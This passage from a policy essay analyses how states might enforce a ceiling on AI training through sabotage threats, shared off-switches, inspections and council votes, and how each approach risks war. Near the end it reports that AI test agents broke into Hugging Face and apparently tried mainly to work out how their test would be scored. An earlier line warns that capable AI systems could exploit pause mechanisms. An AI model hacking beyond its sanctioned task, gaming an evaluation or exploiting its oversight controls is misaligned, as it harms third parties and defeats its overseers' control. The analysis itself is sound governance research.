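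A pause can still do harm. The Singapore paper points out that some systems perform critical tasks, such as driving, that something else has to take over when they stop. Stopping only training would be better, but that needs hardware that can reliably distinguish training from running existing models. The paper also warns of human error in emergency mechanisms and of capable AI systems that learn to exploit them. If a hostile hacker could trigger a pause, the mechanism would be a serious weakness in any country's economy.

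The United States would gain a way to stop a Chinese training run without a war, and China would gain some control over the larger American industry. Both might still refuse, especially for military data centres. Barnett expects that some states will not even want inspectors to track the chips in those sites, so they are very unlikely to let a rival turn the chips off. But if the agreement exempts military sites, a government could cheat by doing its training run in one.

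The switch would also have to be in the chips that each country uses. AsiaOne reports that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own. Chinese factories would therefore have to build in a switch that Americans could use, and American inspectors would have to check that they had done so. American chips would likewise need a switch that China could use, and Chinese inspectors would have to check them.

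Finally, the sabotage has to happen before the training run ends. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a finished model would no longer depend on the data center where it was trained.

### Giving many states a switch

A "multi-sovereign" version of MAIM would spread the power to stop AI projects much more widely. States would create an international organization to hold most of the world's frontier computing power at a few guarded sites far from cities and to develop AI there under supervision. The organization could punish a misbehaving member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and in the worst cases to computing power. Members would have their own remote off-switches, which about 30% of them could use together even if the organization objected. As a last resort, any state with the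 means could fire missiles at a site.

The low threshold is meant to stop any great power from protecting a dangerous project by rounding up votes, but it also makes mistakes much more likely. In the earlier example of a 15-government council, each government independently has a 70% chance of judging a hall correctly.

| Votes needed to stop a hall | Chance of stopping an innocent hall | Chance of missing an illegal run |
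|---|---|---|
| 5 of 15 | 48% | Less than 0.1% |
| 8 of 15 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 of 15 | 1.5% | 13% |

With five votes, the members would almost never miss an illegal run, but they would stop nearly half of the innocent halls that anyone accused. That error rate might be tolerable for a three-day pause if accusations were rare, but it would be unacceptable for anything that destroyed the chips.

Governments also vote in blocs. If 100 countries joined, 30 could switch off a project, and NATO alone has 32 members. By joining, China would let the United States and its allies stop Chinese projects whenever they liked. The Soviet Union made a very similar complaint about voting in 1946. The organization could require some votes from outside any one alliance, but if some always had to come from countries friendly to China, China would regain much of its veto.

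States would have a reason to join because the organization would have far more computing power than any country outside it, so a state that stayed out or cheated would fall behind. That incentive exists only after the United States and China have handed over their chips. Before then, the organization has very little to offer the United States, which would give up the most. If other countries instead pushed the great powers into joining by threatening their AI projects, the agreement might be void, like any treaty obtained by illegal threats.

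Each of the few sites has to be in some country, and that country could seize it. American troops could quickly take a site in Nevada, for example. The authority's atomic plants would have had the same weakness, and Acheson's remedy of spreading them among rival countries is the best available for AI too. But whoever seized an AI site might also get the organization's most advanced model, and could then copy it.

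A state that hid a data hall from the organization could also leave the switches out of its chips. The other members would have to find the hall and decide for themselves whether to attack it. The multi-sovereign design reduces the need for states to use force on their own judgment, but it still relies on such force when a state hides a hall, which is the case the design was meant to handle.

### Rules that bind only weaker states

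If nobody can enforce the limit against the United States or China, it will be enforced only against other countries. The MIRI draft sets the same ceiling for all parties, which compares well with the NPT. The NPT allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest from having them. India has always refused to join the NPT because it considers this discriminatory, and it built its own bomb.

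The inequality in the AI draft is in who controls the rules. The United States and China can each refuse a challenge inspection at home, but Brazil cannot refuse one that both of them want. Together they can amend the agreement for all parties. Other parties can make recommendations, which the Executive Council can ignore. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting geopolitical reality, and they would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining.

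Brazil has no right to break the rules just because China gets away with it. If an illegal training run in Brazil could kill everyone, stopping it is worthwhile even if nobody can stop the next one in China. But under unequal enforcement, weaker states would also suffer nearly all of the false alarms. A data hall in Brazil that had followed the rules could lose its chips on evidence too weak to get an inspector into one in Texas.

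Enforcing the limit less strictly against the United States and China would also leave most of the danger unaddressed, because most frontier AI development takes place there. Other governments might reasonably conclude that the agreement exists to protect the two leaders from competition, and would then be slower to report a suspicious data center or join sanctions.

The drafters could narrow the gap even though no one can force the United States to comply. They could let a group of parties from different regions, ten for example, call an inspection in any country, including the United States. A Council member that refused could lose its vote and its right to take Protective Actions until it let the inspectors in. It could still refuse, but it could not then sabotage a data hall in Brazil in the agreement's name. The United States and China would dislike this rule, and they might accept it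 only if they badly needed other countries' help to track chips.

### What the two governments are discussing

Actual talks between the United States and China are far from any of these designs. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American statement calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese statement calls it the AI Dialogue.

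Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the American and Chinese governments to compare how they test advanced AI models before release and how they keep people in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

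Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that President Trump said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations. That seems inconsistent with his opposition to "globalist regulation", unless he meant that each country would regulate itself. Bessent said the next day that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its chip rules again, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Neither government has publicly proposed inspecting the other's data centres or setting a ceiling on training.

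The talks could still help. If American and Chinese experts learn to test models the same way, they will find it easier to agree later on what counts as dangerous. Barnett recommends a more ambitious exchange, in which the two governments would tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but might if they saw inspections as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

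Barnett considers a refusal of inspections reversible, because a government can change its mind, but he considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. The estimates he cites suggest that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes ten times the draft's ceiling to train today would fit under the ceiling in about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Many more countries could then build such a model, so a bargain between Washington and Beijing would cover less of the danger. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

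## Does shared authorization lower the risk of war?

Sabotage can lead to war whoever authorizes it, and the overall risk depends on both how often states use it and how likely each operation is to start a war. Suppose a council's approval halves the chance that an operation starts a war, but governments that can get approval carry out three times as many operations. The overall risk is then about one and a half times what it was. A council that refuses most requests could lower the risk even if each operation stayed just as dangerous.

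An agreed limit might lower the risk of war by drawing a clearer red line, giving governments better information, making retaliation less likely and making threats of punishment more believable. But each benefit can fail, because governments can argue about the wording, secrets can leak, states outside the agreement can retaliate, and voting takes time.

### Would states fight over AI at all?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents five views of how the race might affect peace. The most reassuring comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. To escape retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one that the rival launched. A first strike on that scale involves thousands of uncertain steps that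 nobody can rehearse together. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a rival from smuggling a small bomb into a port.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that gets AGI second may lose wealth and influence, but its rival still can't safely invade it. State A would then have less reason to sabotage State B's project, with or without an agreement. This is little reassurance if State A has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves, so his argument does not reduce the fear of losing control of AI.

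Leaders may not believe him either. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. His colleague David Frelinger similarly says in *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about their joint strategy, that governments have many chances to misunderstand each other because the race is about expectations. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military value, though he admits that companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to do so.

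Supporters of an agreed limit need governments to believe that ASI is extremely dangerous, since otherwise few will sign. But a government that believes this also has a stronger motive to attack a suspected ASI project, and it may become convinced years before an agreement is ready.

### A red line that everyone can read

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions a threat must meet to deter anyone and finds MAIM weak on most of them. The last column below applies the same conditions to a ceiling on training.

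| Condition | Problem under MAIM, according to MIRI | With an agreed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| B can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | A line at fully automated AI research leaves almost no margin | Better, if the ceiling is low and falls as algorithms improve |
| A can monitor the line | Even developers struggle to predict what a model will be able to do | Better, because chips are easier to count than abilities |
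| A can communicate the line clearly | "Destabilizing" projects have no precise definition | Much better |
| A is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage probably delays a project without stopping it | Slightly better, if inspectors watch B's other chips |
| A is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk escalation | Depends on how united the parties are |
| The threat outweighs the gain | A delay is a small price for a chance at dominance | Better, if B also loses the others' restraint |
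| B responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may make leaders reckless | No change |

An agreement helps most with the red line. MIRI, which favours a halt, recommends drawing it much earlier than MAIM does, for instance when a state makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centres. MIRI also points out that MAIM is circular. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections A can't tell when to carry out the threat. An agreement avoids this problem if B accepts inspections for another reason, such as access to chips.

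A written limit also lets B see how far it can go. Mueller notes that a rival can go right up to a precise red line, where a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. B might do five training runs, each at 90% of the ceiling, and combine the results. B would call these five legal runs, but A would count them as a single illegal one. The drafters could close that loophole, but B's engineers would look for another. The parties could also disagree about what the text means, as fifteen governments did over their own resolution on Iraq.

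A clear ceiling has another drawback, which is that a government that doesn't want a war can no longer pretend that nobody has exceeded it, as it could if the ceiling were vague. If the ceiling is a number and inspectors report that B has exceeded it tenfold, A's ministers have to act or back down in public. Clarity should therefore increase the pressure to respond to deliberate violations, even though it should also make accidental ones less common.

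In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. A ceiling could prolong that period by decades. Her fellow contributor Miles Brundage answers that speed is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right about uncertainty, a ceiling without inspections might be worse than no ceiling, because governments would spend many more years guessing at each other's abilities and intentions.

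### How often is an alarm right?

AI Frontiers gives an example of how such guesses go wrong. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake by watching the chips and missing a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.

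This hypothetical example shows how much a second opinion helps. Suppose analysts flag 1,000 projects for a closer look, and 50 of them (5%) are real breaches. An intelligence service examines all 1,000 and raises the alarm on 90% of the real breaches, but also on 10% of the innocent projects. That produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of the alarms are correct.

| Who has to raise the alarm | Real breaches found, out of 50 | Innocent projects accused, out of 950 | Share of alarms that are right |
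|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two services with independent evidence | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Two services, one of which repeats the other half the time | 42.8 | 52.3 | 45% |
| Two services relying on the same source | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Requiring two independent intelligence services to agree lowers detection from 90% to 81% of real breaches but cuts false alarms by nine tenths. If both services rely on the same source, as several did over Iraq, the reduction in false alarms disappears. Even if one service repeats the other's verdict only half the time, more than half of the joint alarms are wrong.

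Letting each party judge violations for itself can be more dangerous than having one suspicious neighbour. Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, any party may act on its own evidence. If ten parties independently examined a compliant hall, each with the same 10% error rate, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would wrongly report a violation. Most would lack the means or the will to attack, but the hall is safe only if all ten are right or hold back, and each new member adds another government that could get it wrong. Requiring a second party to agree before anyone acts would make the extra members a safeguard.

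Successful agreements also make alarms less reliable. If the threat of inspection deters most cheating, and only 1% of flagged projects are real breaches, an alarm from one service is right 8% of the time, and an alarm raised by two independent services is right 45% of the time. Inspectors would need to get better as compliance improved, at the same time as governments would probably want to cut their budget.

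Waiting for a second opinion gives some breaches time to succeed. Suppose it takes two weeks, and one real run in five finishes during that time. Sabotage then stops about 32 of the 50 breaches, compared with 45 if A acts on one service's assessment. Waiting lets 13 more breaches through but spares about 86 innocent projects. It is the better policy unless a missed breach is more than about seven times as bad as a mistaken attack.

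Anyone who expects ASI to kill everybody will put that ratio far above seven. But at a ratio above 171, the same arithmetic favors destroying all 1,000 flagged projects without waiting for any alarm, even though catching the last five breaches would mean destroying 855 more innocent projects. Hardly anyone would want this, since so many attacks would probably start a war. A mistaken attack on a nuclear power could be a catastrophe, which lowers the ratio. Delay is also less harmful if inspectors can reach a suspect hall within days, as the MIRI draft's deadlines would allow.

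### What inspectors and council members might give away

Spying is a poor substitute for inspection because it looks hostile even when its purpose is peaceful. AI Frontiers points out that the access a state needs to watch a rival's progress would also let it steal the rival's methods. Inspectors who visit by agreement arouse less suspicion, but they may learn just as much.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, share Katzke and Futerman's doubts about inspecting AI in general. In their chapter, they compare AI with nuclear power. An inspector who visits a reactor learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft, so governments could accept inspections without exposing the rest of their defences. Checking what an AI model is for might require seeing its code, its data and how the military uses it.

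Inspectors need less access to verify a limit on computation, since they can count chips and measure how heavily the chips are used without reading anybody's code. However, to confirm that the hall in B is serving banks, they have to learn something about the work itself. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* recommends developing trusted hardware and similar ways for a country to prove its compliance without revealing sensitive information. It also finds that a government has to know what its own AI companies are doing before it can prove anything to a rival, so domestic licences, audits and registers of large computers are part of the country's defences.

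Information about the planned sabotage can leak too. Suppose the council is due to vote on Thursday and B's friends warn B on Monday. B can copy the unfinished model to another city, send its engineers home with the important files, or attack A first. According to AI Frontiers, if each side expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, each has a reason to strike earlier. Mazarr repeats a warning he and his RAND colleagues gave that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

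A warning can also help, because B could use the three days to stop the run, let the inspectors in, or at least get the night staff out of the building. Advance notice mostly hurts operations that depend on surprise, so a council could debate sanctions and inspections openly and leave only requests for sabotage to a small panel.

### Who might hit back

Shared authorization gives some reason to expect less escalation, though least in the cases where war is most likely. If B signed the agreement, it may have promised to tolerate enforcement. It may also hesitate to retaliate against A if dozens of governments have approved the operation and A has stated a limited aim.

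Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. In the auction, how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as how strong it is. A council's approval might convince B that A and its partners care a great deal. But if B's leaders think that ASI is their only protection against domination, they care a great deal too, and the council's approval will not change that.

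Approval also gives B more countries to punish. Suppose A is well defended, but a small neighbour of B voted yes and let A's aircraft cross its airspace. B might attack the neighbour, and the neighbour's allies might then join the fighting. Small countries will foresee this and either vote no or ask for protection first. Granting them protection makes the coalition more formidable, but it also commits more states to a possible war. If B never joined the agreement, it has not promised to refrain from retaliating, and neither has any ally of B outside the agreement.

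Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because the losses would be so obvious. He worries more about limited actions, which seem to involve few losses and little risk but can escalate. A council's approval would probably make a limited action look even safer. A minister who would never have ordered a cyber operation against B on her own responsibility might order one once the council had approved it, even if B was just as likely to respond with missiles.

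### Promises that both sides have to believe

As Delaney explained, A has little reason to trust B's promise to use its finished system peacefully. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is a common explanation of why a state might attack a rival that has not yet harmed it. A fears that B will later be too strong to resist.

A has a commitment problem as well. Its threat works only if B believes that A will leave it alone once B complies. Under unilateral action, B can shut down the run, and A can announce the next day that it suspects another hall. If B expects sabotage either way, it gains little by stopping. Mueller observes that promised rewards raise the same doubts as threats, and that they work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on continued good behaviour.

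Here council approval has a clear advantage over self-judged enforcement. If A needs other governments' votes before it can act, B has some assurance that complying will protect it, especially if inspectors can certify that the run has stopped. That assurance depends on A holding back when the council refuses, which is more likely if A is a middle-sized country that needs its partners.

The game-theory model behind RAND's study of mutual restraint combines the two problems. Two rivals each decide how closely to oversee their own AI industry. They then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a country will be deterred from cheating to get AGI first only if its rival can detect and punish it.

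Sanctions deter cheating only if they can last long enough to outweigh the gain. If cheating is worth 50 to B and sanctions take away 10 a month, they must last more than five months. If the council takes two months to agree on them, B will be deterred only if it expects AGI to be more than seven months away. RAND finds that verification deters less for this reason as AGI comes to seem imminent, and that only measures tied to what happens after AGI might still deter cheating. It recommends designing these measures early. States could agree, for example, to deny a cheater any share of the medicines and technologies that other countries' AI systems later produce, though this would matter little to B if its own system could produce them all.

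So delay is worst in the last months before AGI, when A will also be most tempted to skip the vote. Automatic sanctions, like the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, would reduce the delay. Making sabotage automatic is much riskier, since one false alarm would be enough to start it.

A vote can make the threat more believable, because governments that have publicly committed themselves to act suffer politically if they back down. But a public debate also shows B which members are unsure, and B then has to win over only enough of them to block the decision. The United States and China could veto the decision themselves.

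### Forces for enforcement look like forces for attack

To enforce the limit, A needs to know where B's data centres are, have a way into their computers and perhaps keep missiles within range. B will see maps, malware and missiles that A would also need to start a war. If B responds by preparing to attack A's data centres, A feels less safe and prepares further. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one country takes for its own safety make another feel threatened. Mueller warns that the ability to punish a rival by force can create such a dilemma.

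An agreement might give governments a reason to build their enforcement tools differently, though it would not change what a missile can do. Vaynman and Volpe show that policy can make technologies distinguishable even when they began almost alike. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, and left the space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. Outsiders could then tell the two apart by how they were deployed.

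Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by giving it separate hardware or a digital watermark that inspectors could check. Their proposal concerns AI systems, but the idea also applies to the means of enforcement. B needs to see that a tool would help stop an illegal training run but be of almost no use for anything else.

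| Means of enforcement | Could A also use it to start a war? | What might reassure B |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles aimed at data centres | Yes, with new targets | Very little |
| Secret access to B's computers | Yes, and B can't check how far it reaches | Little, because showing it to B would let B close it |
| A switch that pauses training and that several states control | Hardly, unless the pause also stops essential services | B helps to run it and can test it |
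| Inspectors and chip registers | Only as a source of targets | B knows what they see |

Cyber operations do the least physical harm, but they are a poor option for lowering the risk of war. State A can display a missile without making it useless, but if it shows state B the weakness it plans to exploit, B will fix it. A therefore keeps its access secret, and B has to assume that it extends to the power grid and the army's communications as well as the data hall.

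Joint control might help if no member could use the tools alone. If officers from several countries, including one that B trusted, had to release them together, B could be more confident that A was not about to use them in a territorial dispute. But A would almost certainly keep its own missiles and cyber units because it has other enemies. Those national forces would threaten B as much as before, even if B could easily distinguish the joint force from an invasion force.

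Some useful capabilities are much less threatening. Mueller lists better protection for data centres, most of which adds little offensive power, and the ability to identify attackers, which he considers desirable without reservation. An agreement that funded a shared centre for investigating cyberattacks would give every member something it wanted without giving any of them a new weapon.

### An intrusion that no government ordered

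Hackers broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the hackers were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, which it had been testing for hacking skills. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored.

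Both companies were American, and the week's delay did not cause an international crisis. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese laboratory in the middle of a large training run, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of programs working together and traced them to American computers. If both governments had announced that they were ready to sabotage each other's projects, the American government would have been the obvious suspect. Beijing would have had little reason to believe Washington's truthful denial. OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done, so for that week American officials could not have offered a better explanation.

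A policy of sabotage makes accidents more dangerous even when nobody carries it out, because an accident can be mistaken for sabotage. An agreement can reduce this problem by requiring governments to declare their operations, so that investigators can treat an undeclared intrusion as more likely to be a crime or an accident. They can't draw that inference if any party keeps its operations secret. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could also help, provided the government being contacted knows what its companies' agents are doing.

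RAND's exercises suggest that officials would find such a week very hard. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players acted as American policymakers in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China stirred up American anger about AI and lost jobs, then turned to physical attacks on AI facilities. The players struggled to work out who was responsible soon enough for the answer to be useful, because protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and physical attacks were mixed together. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a related exercise about rogue AI. Its participants put rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents among their top priorities, and wanted a response plan before the crisis began.

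### Playing out the crisis

In Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, teams usually represent governments and companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects slowed, but neither stopped, and the result was fairly stable. MIRI acknowledges that this observation rests on few exercises.

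RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study attacks on a rival's AI industry. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is meant to show under what conditions competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

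That modesty is appropriate because a handful of games can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of but can't show how likely it is. The players know that no one will die, and a different scenario or a bolder player might change the outcome. League and Dawson (2026) faced a similar difficulty when they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Their article is titled "Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out."

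Breakwater's three questions are also about when states attack, not who authorizes the attacks. To test whether authorization matters, researchers could give many groups the same crisis over a hall. Some groups would have no agreement, some would have a ceiling that each player enforced alone, and some would have a council that had to approve any sabotage. The hall would be innocent in half of the games, and the players would not know which. Researchers could then compare how often each arrangement led to a mistaken attack, a missed breach or a war.
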